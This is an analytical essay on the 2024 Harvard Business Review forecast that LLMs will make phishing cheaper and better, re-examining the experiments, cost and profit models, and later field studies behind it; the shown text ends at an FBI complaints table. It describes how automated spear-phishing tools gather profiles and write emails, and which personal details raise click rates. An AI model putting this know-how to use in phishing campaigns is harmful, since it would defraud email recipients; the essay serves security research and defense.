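# "AI Will Increase the Quantity — and Quality — of Phishing Scams": the 2024 Harvard Business Review argument and the evidence since

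## What did the article claim, and where did its numbers come from?

Phishing means sending messages that pose as legitimate ones to trick people into clicking a link, giving up credentials or sending money. Most of it is generic phishing, in which the attacker sends one message to many people with little or no tailoring and counts on a few to fall for it. In spear phishing, the attacker writes to one particular person, using facts about that person. Security researchers call the search for those facts reconnaissance. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, such as GPT-4 and Claude, that generate and interpret text. Researchers expected early on that criminals would use them for both kinds of phishing.

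On 30 May 2024, Harvard Business Review published *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, a short article by Fred Heiding, Bruce Schneier and Arun Vishwanath that told managers what to expect. Heiding was then a computer science researcher at Harvard. He now runs Menlo Park Intelligence and works at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, according to *Dr Fred Heiding*, a profile by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known security writer, is at the Harvard Kennedy School. Vishwanath, of Avant Research Group, studies why people fall for phishing and wrote *The Weakest Link* (2022) about it.

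Their argument starts from a trade-off. Generic phishing costs next to nothing per recipient and seldom works. Spear phishing works much better, but somebody has to research and write every message, so it does not scale. Attackers had to choose, as the authors put it, between "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective". They then divided a phishing attack into five phases:

1. collecting targets
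2. collecting information about the targets
3. creating emails
4. sending emails
5. validating and improving the emails

They wrote that LLMs can automate each of these. If that is right, a personal message costs about as much as a bulk one, and the attacker no longer has to choose between them. The authors therefore "expect phishing to increase drastically in quality and quantity over the coming years". They thought LLMs would overtake human writers of phishing in the same period, and that attackers would use fake voice and video as well as email. They also thought attackers would gain more than defenders, since a company can patch its software but not its staff. The article also includes a small test of LLMs as phishing detectors and three recommendations to companies.

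The article supports its forecasts with two figures near the top, neither of which has a footnote. As evidence for the forecast about quality, the authors wrote that 60% of participants in their research fell victim to "AI-automated" phishing, which was comparable to the success of messages by human experts. They supported the forecast about quantity with the finding that automating the whole process cut the cost of an attack by more than 95%, with equal or greater success.

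### The 2023 experiment

The 60% comes from an experiment that the three men ran in the summer of 2023 with Jeremy Bernstein of MIT. The earliest write-up is a paper for the Black Hat security conference, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues. A later preprint with the same title, by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), added a cost analysis and a fifth author, Peter Park. The final version, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024), appeared in the journal IEEE Access on 11 March 2024.

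The team recruited 112 people through flyers and mailing lists at a university (identified as Harvard in the Black Hat version) and promised each a $5 Amazon gift card. Recruits filled in a short survey about their hobbies, the brands they bought and the newsletters they read, and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The team did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that it would record who clicked. It then used a spreadsheet function to assign them at random to four groups of about 28, and sent each group a different Starbucks-themed email.

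The control group received a real generic phishing email that scammers had sent to Starbucks customers. Another group received a gift-card offer written by GPT-4. A third group received a gift-card offer that people wrote using the V-Triad, Vishwanath's rules for writing deceptive emails by hand. The rules cover credibility (whether a message looks legitimate), compatibility (whether it makes sense for this recipient to get it), and customizability (whether it behaves as the recipient expects when they interact with it). On compatibility, for example, a link to next semester's timetable convinces only students of the right university. For the last group, a person had GPT-4 revise the email over several drafts until it named the recipient's university, then added a logo. The authors later called this email semi-automated.

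The outcome was the click-through rate, the share of recipients who clicked the link. It does not measure lost passwords or money, and recipients could lose neither in this experiment because the link led to a page explaining the study.

| Email | All recipients | Active recipients only | Midpoint | Figure in Harvard Business Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing (control) | 19% | 28% | 23.5% | none |
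| GPT-4 alone | 30% | 44% | 37% | 37% |
| V-Triad, by hand | 69% | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad (semi-automated) | 43% | 81% | 62% | 62% |

There are two rates for each email because many recruits went silent. Only 77 of the 112 answered the follow-up message and claimed their reward. Heiding and colleagues suspected that the rest seldom read their email, so they worked out a second set of rates that left out anyone who had neither clicked nor answered. The same people clicked in both counts; only the denominator changes. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one therefore gives the active share of each group: about 68% in the control and GPT-4 groups, 87% in the V-Triad group and just 53% in the semi-automated group. (The average is 69%, or 77 people out of 112, so the reading fits.)

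That imbalance matters a good deal for the claim that AI-assisted emails did as well as the experts'. Among all recipients, the V-Triad email beat the semi-automated one by 26 points, but among active recipients the semi-automated email was 2 points ahead. The tie with human experts appears only when the inactive half of one group is excluded. Anyone who clicked counted as active automatically, while those who did not click had to answer a later email about a gift card to be counted. Someone who had just spotted a gift-card scam would probably ignore that email, so the active count may leave out some of the most alert recipients.

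The Harvard Business Review article reported 37%, 74% and 62%, the exact midpoints of the ranges, without giving the ranges themselves. Each range runs between two rates with different denominators, so its midpoint doesn't estimate any meaningful quantity. The percentages also obscure how small the groups were. With about 28 people in each, the all-recipient rates come to roughly 5 clicks for the control email, 8 for GPT-4, 12 for the semi-automated email and 19 for the V-Triad. The 95% confidence interval for 12 clicks in 28 is about 27% to 61%. The team had calculated beforehand that 100 to 125 participants would be enough, but that calculation assumed a large effect. The sample is big enough to show that a carefully written email gets more clicks than a generic scam email, but too small to settle whether an email written by GPT-4 alone does.

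The article also omits the control group, so a manager can compare GPT-4's 37% only with the experts' 74%. The control email, an old scam taken from the internet, got between 19% and 28% from the same population. GPT-4's advantage over it was 11 to 16 points, or about three people.

The absolute click rates deserve more caution than the differences between groups. Participants had signed up to receive emails and been promised a gift card, and anyone who did not click got the same message again three days later. In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues thought that real generic phishing would get fewer clicks than the 19% they measured. Every email also had a footer saying it was part of a research study and did not come from Starbucks. Only one participant mentioned the footer afterwards, and the team argued that it could not have affected the comparison because all four emails had it. That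 is a fair defense of the ranking, but it leaves open whether six in ten employees would click.

### What the experiment did not test

The Harvard Business Review article claims that AI makes "hyper-personalized" spear phishing cheap, but the experiment used no such emails. Everyone in a group received essentially the same message, because the team wanted a clean comparison between methods. The team used the survey answers mainly to pick a brand, and its choice, Starbucks, was not a close fit. More than 60% of recruits had named Amazon as a shop they used, while Starbucks was among those named by more than 5%. A new Starbucks had opened near the campus. The only personal details in the emails were a first name and a university, and the email GPT-4 wrote unaided left out the university.

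The experiment compared four ways of writing to a student population, but it did not test whether a message tailored to one person works better than one that uses no information about the recipient. The team collected some suggestive evidence on that point by asking participants why they had or had not clicked. The answers conflicted, with the free gift card attracting some people and striking others as the obvious sign of a scam. Heiding and colleagues concluded in the journal version that phishing must suit the individual to work well. That was a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment had not tested it. A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) classed the 2023 work as only "semi-personalized" in their follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

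GPT-4's gift-card email also lacked the logo and university name that the V-Triad and semi-automated emails included, so part of its lower score may come from that rather than from weaker writing.

### Where the 60% came from

The body of the article clearly labels the three emails: "automated" means GPT-4 alone (37%), "manual" means the V-Triad (74%), and "semi-automated" means GPT-4 with human experts checking the result (62%). But the article opens by claiming that 60% of participants fell for "AI-automated" phishing in research the authors had published "earlier this year", which can only mean the IEEE Access paper. The only result in that paper close to 60% is the 62% for the semi-automated email. Most likely, the authors rounded 62% down and dropped the "semi".

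The slip changes the meaning, because on the article's own figures, emails that GPT-4 wrote without help did half as well as the experts', and an expert had worked on the ones that came close. Heiding and colleagues were careful about this in the journal version, where they wrote that LLM emails were "not (yet)" as successful as manual ones. In the follow-up, they described the AI models of 2023 as having performed "far worse than human experts". Their latest paper, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), defines an attack as fully automated only if no human intervenes from information gathering to delivery. None of the 2023 emails would qualify, since GPT-4 had taken over only one of the five phases, and people chose the brand, wrote GPT-4's instructions and sent the messages.

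### Where the 95% came from

The cost figure is harder to trace because the authors attributed it to "new research" and did not show how they calculated it. The explanation below is therefore an inference, though it closely fits the figure.

The preprint contains a calculation of break-even revenue, the least an attacker must earn from each success to cover the cost of the attack. The only cost is the attacker's time:

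break-even revenue = (hourly cost × hours of work) ÷ (success rate × number of recipients)

Heiding and colleagues estimated that spear phishing 112 people by hand takes 590 minutes, which costs $983.33 if the attacker's time is worth $100 an hour. (The preprint has a misprint here, $98.33, but the next line uses the correct amount.) At a 66% success rate, 112 emails produce about 74 clicks, so each click costs roughly $13.30. The journal version has the same calculation with a wage of $34.55 an hour, the average for US employees in January 2024.

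| Method | Minutes of work | Success rate | Break-even at $100 an hour | Break-even at $34.55 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing by hand | 590 | 66% | $13.30 | $4.60 |
| Semi-automated spear phishing | 127 | 43% | $4.40 | $1.52 |
| Fully automated spear phishing | 15 | 66% | $0.34 | $0.12 |
| Generic phishing by hand | 15 | 19% | $1.17 | $0.41 |
| Generic phishing with GPT-4 | 5 | 30% | $0.25 | $0.09 |

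Moving from manual to semi-automated spear phishing cuts the break-even revenue by 67%, and moving to full automation cuts it by 97%. These percentages are the same in both versions because the wage cancels out. Generic phishing with GPT-4 costs even less, but its 30% success rate cannot be the "equal or greater" rate in the article. Only full automation fits both the 95% saving and the success rate. It would also explain the article's claim that full automation brings the cost of personal emails down to that of mass emails ($0.34 against $0.25). When the team later timed the work, human-checked AI was about 92% faster than doing everything by hand, which is also short of 95%.

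If this is the source, the number is based on a system that did not yet exist. Heiding and colleagues, in the journal version, described fully automated spear phishing as a method for a "future study". They assumed that it would take 15 minutes, the same as generic phishing, and used the 66% success rate from emails written by hand. They did not explain why they chose 66% when the V-Triad emails scored between 69% and 79%. The wage, the success rate and the number of recipients are identical in the manual and fully automated rows, so they cancel, and the calculation reduces to 15 divided by 590.

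The team estimated the 590 minutes from the average time participants took to fill in the survey, a little over five minutes each, as a stand-in for how long an attacker would need to find the same information. They called the proxy imperfect. It is probably too low, since looking up a stranger takes longer than answering questions about oneself, and in that respect the true saving could be larger than 97%. Other simplifications make the saving look larger than it is. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the LLM and the time needed to build the tool, and it assumes the work takes 15 minutes however long the target list is. With a million recipients, the break-even revenue falls to about a thousandth of a cent. The percentage therefore depends on the chosen campaign size as much as on the technology.

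The formula counts a click as a "success", though most clicks on a phishing link may earn the attacker nothing. The $13.30 is the average amount each click must bring in, including those that earn nothing. In the journal version, the team mislabelled these dollar amounts as costs per email. Labour cost $339.74 for 112 emails, or about $3 each.

The journal version then gives a more general model, which is the closest the authors come to deriving the forecast. For each potential victim x, let p(x) be the probability of success, r(x) the revenue from a success and c(x) the cost of trying. A profit-seeking attacker targets x whenever p(x) × r(x) is greater than c(x). If c falls for everybody, anyone who was worth attacking before still is, and some people who weren't may become so. The number of targets, the attacker's profit and the expected number of victims therefore either rise or stay the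 same. Raising p has the same effect.

The proof is sound and supports the direction of the forecast, but it doesn't support the word "drastically". That would require knowing how many people are worth between $0.34 and $13.30 per click to an attacker, and the team had no data on what victims are worth. If most people with an email address were already above the higher threshold, cheaper attacks would add few new targets, and something other than the cost of writing would have to be holding attackers back.

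Harvard Business Review's readers saw none of these assumptions. Business Insider reported the 95% as something researchers had found in a study. Yet Heiding and Lermen (2024) were still describing similar figures as a hypothesis in the abstract for *Devising and detecting spear phishing using data scraping, large language models*, a talk dated 6 August 2024, more than two months after the article came out. They listed the same five phases and wrote that they "hypothesize" a click-through rate similar to the experts' and a cost reduction of up to 99%. Speakers often submit abstracts months ahead, so the wording may have lagged behind what the team knew, and they may have had unpublished cost estimates in May. But they had not yet tried the complete system on people. The sample emails from their later trial, which had 101 participants, invite applications by mid-November 2024.

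## Does automating the whole attack make personalised phishing pay?

In late 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested a tool that automated the whole attack. It used GPT-4o to search the web for a named person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compile a profile of that person's work, interests and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from the profile, and the tool sent it and logged any click. The team recruited 101 people in the same way as in 2023, and they too expected marketing emails. Participants gave their university and field when signing up, and the tool used both to find the right person online.

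### Four emails, 101 people

The team again assigned the recruits at random to four groups. The control group received a generic phishing email, which the team had adapted from spam, inviting them to a paid research workshop. Everyone in the human-expert group received the same email, which invited students of any subject to apply for research assistant posts. The team wrote it using the V-Triad and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion. For the third group, the tool worked alone. For the fourth, the semi-automated group, two authors could correct the profile or the wording before the tool sent each email.

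The click-through rate was 12% for the control email, 54% for the human expert's emails, 54% for the fully automated emails and 56% for the semi-automated ones. The two authors changed the wording of 48% of the semi-automated emails, mostly by a word or two, but this made no measurable difference to click-through.

The groups were even smaller than in 2023. In the fully automated group, 14 of 26 people clicked (54%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 71%). The control email got 3 clicks from 26 people, and its interval (4% to 29%) lies wholly below the automated group's, so the tool's emails clearly beat this particular control. The tie with the expert is much less certain, because a true gap of more than 25 points in either direction would fit the data.

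A formatting mistake makes the tie even less certain. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended across the last 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, and Heiding and colleagues compared that 72% with the 54% for the whole group. The better comparison is with the 13 people who got the email as intended, of whom 5 clicked (38%). Even that difference could be due to chance, but the experiment can't show whether the click rate for a correctly formatted expert email is really 54% or closer to 38%.

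The control email was also a weak baseline. It advertised a $320 workshop starting on 1 February 2024, with a discount for registering by 25 January. The sample emails for the other groups gave deadlines in mid-November 2024, so the workshop had presumably started nine months before the invitation arrived. The emails from the expert and the tool offered a free place on a research project. Some of the 42-point gap must come from the offer rather than from the writing or the personal details.

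The reconnaissance worked well. The team rated 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% identified the right person but contained little information, and 4% described somebody else. Students and researchers are probably easier to look up than most people, though, and these participants had told the tool where they studied or worked and in what field.

Personalisation did not visibly raise the click rate above that of one well-judged email, so the case for automation rests on its cost. The tool tailored every email to one person's projects and interests, while the expert wrote a single email for the whole group, and both got 54% of recipients to click. Recipients did notice the tailoring. Among those who answered the follow-up questions, about 40% in the two AI groups said the personal details had made them trust the email, against about 20% in the expert group.

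### The profit model

In 2023 the team had counted every click as a success. This time Heiding and colleagues added a conversion rate, the probability that a click leads to revenue for the attacker:

profit per hour = (payoff × click-through rate × conversion rate − wage × time − fixed cost) ÷ time

Everything inside the brackets is per recipient. The payoff is $136, an industry estimate of what a successful phishing attack brings in. The conversion rate is 2.35% in the middle case. The wage is what the attacker could earn in an ordinary job, $34.55 an hour in the United States, so a profit of zero means that phishing pays as much as that job would. The fixed cost is one cent for sending each email, plus four cents for the LLM if the attacker uses one.

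A fully automated email has an expected revenue of $1.72 ($136 × 0.538 × 0.0235). The team allowed one minute of the attacker's time per email, worth 58 cents. Subtracting that and five cents of fixed cost leaves a little over $1.09 per email, or about $66 an hour. The expert's email has almost the same expected revenue, $1.73, but the team allowed 30 minutes for it, worth $17.28, so it loses about $15.55 per email, or $31 an hour.

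| Method | Clicks | Minutes allowed per recipient | Hourly profit at 0.6% conversion | At 2.35% | At 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing (control) | 3 of 26 | 15 | −$34.20 | −$33.10 | −$29.60 |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 30 | −$33.70 | −$31.10 | −$22.90 |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 1 | −$11.20 | $65.70 | $309.60 |
| Semi-automated | 14 of 25 | 4.4 | −$24.60 | $7.40 | $108.80 |

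At US wages, full automation earns an attacker more than an ordinary job once about 0.85% of clicks lead to money, while an attacker who spends half an hour on every recipient needs more than 23%.

Putting the semi-automated row's average time of 4.4 minutes into the formula gives a loss of $11 an hour in the middle case, not the listed gain of $7.40. The figures differ because Heiding and colleagues defined hourly profit as an average over recipients, which gives a lot of weight to the emails that took hardly any time to check. An attacker working through a whole list would make the $11 loss, because their hourly profit would be the total profit divided by the total time.

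These figures exclude the cost of building the tool, which the team put at $16,120 (260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour). Dividing that cost by the profit per email gives the number of people an attacker must target to recover it. In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues used a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour and got 2,859 people at the high conversion rate, 10,213 at the middle one and 54,123 at the low one. In the journal version they used a global average wage of $2.25, which lowered the numbers to 2,832, 9,878 and 45,860. At US wages, the attacker must target about 14,700 people at the middle rate and never recovers the cost at the low rate, because every email loses money.

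They also wrote that AI overtakes the human expert at around 5,000 targets, whatever the conversion rate. Their own inputs put the crossover at about 6,200 with the Russian wage and above 15,000 with the global one, because cheap labour lowers the cost of writing by hand.

Neither version includes a calculation for the abstract's claim that AI increases profitability by "up to 50 times". The closest match is the preprint's high-conversion case at Russian wages, where full automation earns $338.60 an hour and the expert $6.10, a ratio of 55. The ratio is that large mainly because the expert earns barely more than an ordinary job would pay. Per recipient, full automation earns $5.64 and the expert $3.07.

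The claims about cost have drifted as well. The 92% saving from human-checked AI is in human time (2 minutes 41 seconds per email against about 34 minutes), but in the conclusion of the journal version it becomes a 92% cut in costs. O'Neill and Heiding (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, an article for Lawfare, wrote that automation may cut the cost of spear phishing by "up to 99 percent at scale", a figure that Heiding and Lermen had offered as a hypothesis nine months earlier. On the model's inputs, the saving is 99.7% (five cents instead of $17.29) if the attacker spends no time on each email, and 96% with the one minute that the team allowed. The words "at scale" also matter, because even an attacker who spends no time on each email must send about 130,000 emails before the saving reaches 99% if they have to pay for the tool.

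The LLM now costs very little to use. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 paper, estimates from current rates for commercial models that writing one tailored email costs between 0.2 and 0.4 cents. That covers only writing from facts already gathered, whereas the four cents included the reconnaissance. But a saving of three or four cents per email is tiny compared with the cost of a minute of somebody's time.

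### Who spends half an hour on each email?

The comparison with the expert depends heavily on those 30 minutes. Two of the authors took about that long per target when they did the tool's job by hand for four people, averaging 23 minutes for research and 10 for writing the email. For the human-expert group, however, the team wrote one email and sent it to 24 people without researching them individually. The model therefore combines the cost of individual research with the click rate of an email that involved none. If the half hour is spread over the 24 recipients, it comes to 75 seconds each, and the expert earns about $48 an hour instead of losing $31.

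The model also counts 15 minutes of work per recipient for generic phishing, even though every recipient gets the same text. If an attacker instead spends 15 minutes in total on a message, sends it to 1,000 people and only 1% of them click, the formula gives about $53 an hour. With 10,000 recipients, it gives over $800. The model shows convincingly that a machine is cheaper than a person at researching strangers one by one, but most phishing never involved that kind of research.

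Heiding and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that their single email suited everyone because every recipient was a student or researcher. A company or a mixed population, they said, would need a new version for each kind of recipient, and each version takes time. That is a fair point, and the dispute then depends on how many people one good email can suit. At the team's click rates, a version written by hand has to suit about 28 people to earn as much per recipient as the tool does. If full automation needs no human time, as the team wrote elsewhere in the paper, the number is nearer 340. Many pretexts, such as a notice to all staff about their pay, suit more people than that, though perhaps not with a 54% click rate. The experiment can't settle the question because both kinds of email went to the same sort of people.

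### From clicks to money

The conversion rates come from legitimate marketing. The 2.35% is the median across industries, the low figure is for real estate, and the high figure is for food and drink. Heiding and colleagues said they used marketing rates because the literature had no credible estimates for phishing.

Oest, Zhang and colleagues monitored traffic to phishing pages for a year and counted 4.8 million victims who visited one (*Sunrise to Sunset*, 2020). At least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. That rate is close to the model's high case and would put full automation at about $288 an hour. However, a small set of very successful campaigns accounted for 89% of the victims, so a typical campaign probably did much worse. Attackers also may not keep the money from a fraudulent transaction, because banks can reverse it.

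The payoff is just as uncertain. Heiding and colleagues gave a range from $10 for a low-value password to more than $10,000 for fraud against a company. With a $10 payoff, an attacker who fully automates loses $30 an hour at US wages.

The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and the team acknowledged that this probably makes its profit estimates too high. In the middle case, one automated email in 79 pays off, so each payoff takes 79 minutes of sending. If the attacker also spent an hour on each victim, the profit would drop from $66 an hour to about $22. At two and a half hours per victim, there would be no profit. The same extra work would hardly change the economics of writing by hand, where each payoff already takes about 39 hours.

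Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research studied these constraints long before LLMs. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he separated scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from those that need some effort for each person. Effort per person pays only against unusually valuable targets, and most people aren't, which helps explain why so many careless users come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may open the occasional bank account. But finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. LLMs reduce this cost.

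Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, classed well-researched spear phishing as an attack that does not scale. He also showed how cost limits an attacker's choice of victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Such traits are rare, so most good targets escape.

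Cheaper attempts greatly relax that requirement. In the profit model, an attempt by hand costs $17.29, so it has to bring in $136 about once in every 8 tries to break even. An automated attempt costs 63 cents and has to succeed only once in 217 tries. With the same one good target in 10,000, the trait needs to be 46 times as common among good targets, rather than about 1,270 times. This illustrates the team's earlier proof about cheaper attacks and additional targets, and it supports the Harvard Business Review forecast better than the hourly profits do.

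But Herley argued that the cost of an attack includes cashing out, which he thought was the hard part for bank accounts. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) explains why. A bank can reverse a transfer out of a hacked account once the customer complains, so the thief needs a mule to receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Suppose a mule receives $100, keeps $10 and sends the thief $90. The bank then takes the $100 back from the mule and returns it to the customer, which leaves the mule $90 out of pocket. The thief can use each mule only until the first victims notice the theft.

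Florêncio and Herley concluded that the supply of money mules, not of passwords, limits this kind of fraud. They pointed out that stolen credentials sold for around 5% of the money in the account or less, which makes little sense if accounts are easy to empty. PayPal drew 40% of phishing attacks in 2007, while the four largest US investment firms together drew less than 1%. Those firms held far more money than PayPal, but getting it out was much harder. On this view, a modest fall in stolen passwords would not reduce fraud at all, and by the same logic a large rise need not increase it much.

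This evidence is old, and it concerns consumer bank accounts. In 2014 Herley mentioned ransomware only in passing, as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. Ransomware gangs extorted more than $1 billion in 2023, according to O'Neill and Heiding, and North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in one theft in February 2025. Neither crime depends on a mule emptying a bank account, but both need skilled work after the victim clicks. O'Neill and Heiding acknowledged in May 2025 that AI tools could not yet automate steps such as building malware for a particular network. The mule problem matters most for the ordinary consumer fraud that the $136 payoff is meant to represent.

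When the team summarised its results online in *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, one reader was puzzled that scammers were not already exploiting the method to the full. The reply was that it was "just a matter of time". If research and writing were what held criminals back, cheaper spear phishing should lead to much larger losses. But Herley's work suggests that the limit may be cashing out, in which case more passwords should be stolen and sold at lower prices, while losses grow far more slowly.

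## Have independent tests and real attacks borne the forecast out?

Researchers outside the original team have since run a much larger test of cheap personalisation. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Unlike the recruits in the two earlier trials, they had not signed up for marketing emails; they received the messages at work as part of the university's compulsory phishing training.

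### A test on 7,741 employees

The tool started with only an email address, searched the web for it and read the first five results. Small open LLMs on the team's own hardware then compiled a profile, chose an invented sender and wrote an email. The search found public information about 4,010 people. Of these, 100 chosen at random got spear phishing from a senior security researcher, who spent five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing each email. Another 600 got generic phishing as controls, and the remaining 3,310 got the tool's emails. The 3,731 people with no public information got only generic phishing.

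One of the two generic emails was a password-reset notice that the team adapted from the university's earlier training. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a staff survey.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic (both), recipients with public information only | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
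| Spear phishing by LLMs | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues concluded that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, from 3.9% for generic email to 10.0% (10.4% if only delivered emails are counted). But there was no public information about most of the people in the 3.9% group, and they clicked on generic email less often than the rest, perhaps because more of their accounts were dormant. The controls, for whom there was public information, also received generic email and are a fairer baseline, at 5.9%. Compared with them, personalisation raised the click rate by 4.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 7), or a factor of about 1.8. The paper also gives a ratio of 2.74, which matches the data only if hand-written emails are included.

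The 4.5-point gain is still good evidence that automated tailoring works, and better evidence than the 101-person trial could provide. But some of the gain may come from the type of email rather than the personal details. The tailored emails were mostly conference invitations, seminar announcements and offers to collaborate, and nobody received generic versions of these.

A week before the first email, the university told all staff that phishing training was coming, sent them learning materials and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues had to give this warning. They treat their click rates as a lower bound because an earlier field experiment found more clicks among people who weren't warned. That is reasonable for the absolute rates, but the warning's effect on the gap between emails is harder to predict. Staff had practised on password-reset notices, so the warning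 might have protected them best against the password-reset email. But the survey invitation, which they hadn't practised on, drew no more clicks, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the gap.

Czybik and colleagues found that the tool's tailored emails worked worst on the people it had the most information about. They split recipients into three groups by profile length. Tailored emails got 12.7% of people with short profiles to click and 12.1% of those with medium ones, but only 6.3% of those with long ones. Generic emails got between 5% and 7% in all three groups, so tailoring added almost nothing for people with long profiles. The team found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and strayed from the facts in the profile. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as the other groups did, which suggests that the writing was at fault rather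 than extra wariness in that group, although each generic figure rests on only about 180 people.

### What is the extra click worth?

Tailoring cost about three cents per email, almost all of it for computing. In the profit model's middle case, the average click is worth about $3.20 to the attacker ($136 × 2.35%). A rise in the click rate from 3.9% to 10.0% is therefore worth about 20 cents per email, or about 15 cents using the fairer comparison, and both are several times the cost of tailoring.

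The result does not depend much on the exact inputs. Tailoring emails pays whenever the average click is worth more than about 66 cents, which is true even at the model's lowest conversion rate. It does not pay if a successful scam brings in only $10. The calculation assumes that someone who clicks on a tailored email is as likely to lose money as someone who clicks on a generic one, but the Braunschweig study did not measure this.

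The researcher's emails were worth about 44 cents more per recipient than the tool's, but seven minutes of work costs about $4 at US wages. Writing by hand would be better only if an attacker could hire an equally skilled writer for less than about $4 an hour. That is above the global average wage of $2.25, but few people with a security researcher's skills work for that little. This test therefore supports the economic half of the 2024 argument.

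### Do LLMs write as well as people?

The Braunschweig test does not support the claim of parity with human experts. The researcher's emails got more than twice as many clicks as the tool's, and the 95% confidence interval for the researcher's rate (17% to 34%) lies above the tool's 10.4%. The comparison was also more evenly matched than in the 101-person trial, where one expert email went to the whole group. In Braunschweig, the researcher and the tool both tailored every message, worked from the same kind of public information and used the same invented senders.

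The models were weak, however, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The team chose them because it assumed that an attacker would avoid commercial services that might detect the abuse. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles. Czybik and colleagues regard the researcher's 24.2% as an upper bound for better models, but that figure came from one person working for seven minutes per target. A stronger model might exceed it, though the experiment can't show whether today's models would.

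Parity between AI and human writers is easier to believe for generic phishing. GPT-4o's survey invitation did about as well as the password-reset notice. Czybik and colleagues also cite a trial with 9,129 recipients at another university, in which LLM-written emails did as well as those written by communications professionals.

A smaller study from Brigham Young University slightly favoured the LLM. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; journal version August 2026) showed 25 people 12 text messages each. GPT-4 had written half of them and students the other half, using facts the participants had supplied. Participants ranked the printed messages and marked the point above which they would click. They would have clicked on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students'.

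The 6.7-point difference has a confidence interval from about 3 points in the students' favour to 16 in GPT-4's, so the study did not establish that either did better or that they did equally well. Adjusting for topic and length narrowed the gap. The *Daily Herald*, a Utah newspaper, nevertheless reported in *Raising the alarm* (2026) that AI "often exceeded" people in deceptiveness.

The human writers probably explain much of the contrast with Braunschweig. They were students who had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages for extra credit. The researchers discarded about a third of these messages as incomplete or unusable, which helped the human side, but the rest were still written by beginners in a hurry. GPT-4 was also more capable than the models in Braunschweig, and it did not have to find any facts for itself. Participants only stated what they would do, in front of an interviewer,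 and had no link to click.

### Which personal details make an email believable?

The same group took up this question in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026). They asked 180 US workers for details of their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight emails to each at four levels of personalisation. The first level used only the name of the workplace. The second added the recipient's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker's first name and a shared project. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

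The share who said they would open the link was 31.9% at the first level, 36.4% at the second, 36.3% at the third and 43.0% at the fourth. Only the fourth level, which used a coworker and a shared project, was clearly higher than the first. Names and job titles, the easiest facts to find, made no clear difference. An attacker who starts with an email address and five search results will often lack the coworker and project details. Emails in which a stranger mentioned the coworker had the highest share, at 47.3%, but they were all at the fourth level, so the study cannot separate the effect of the coworker's name from that of the project.

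Wrong details made the emails less convincing. A third of participants' comments about personalisation were negative, usually because a detail did not fit. One person rejected an email about lesson plans because they don't write lesson plans. This is consistent with the Braunschweig result for long profiles, since a model that adds more material, or strays further from it, has more chances to get something wrong.

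Among people who did not intend to click, the share who said they would report the email fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, while the share who would just delete it rose. This may be the most worrying result for companies, because if employees behave this way in practice, security teams will receive fewer reports of the better attacks. However, the study measured only stated intentions, not how often people click in a real inbox.

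### Has phishing increased?

Heiding and colleagues predicted in 2024 that phishing would grow "drastically" in quantity as well as quality. The figures below show what Americans reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) about phishing and spoofing, and about business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. They come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

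| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing, complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing and spoofing, losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Business email compromise, complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise, losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |

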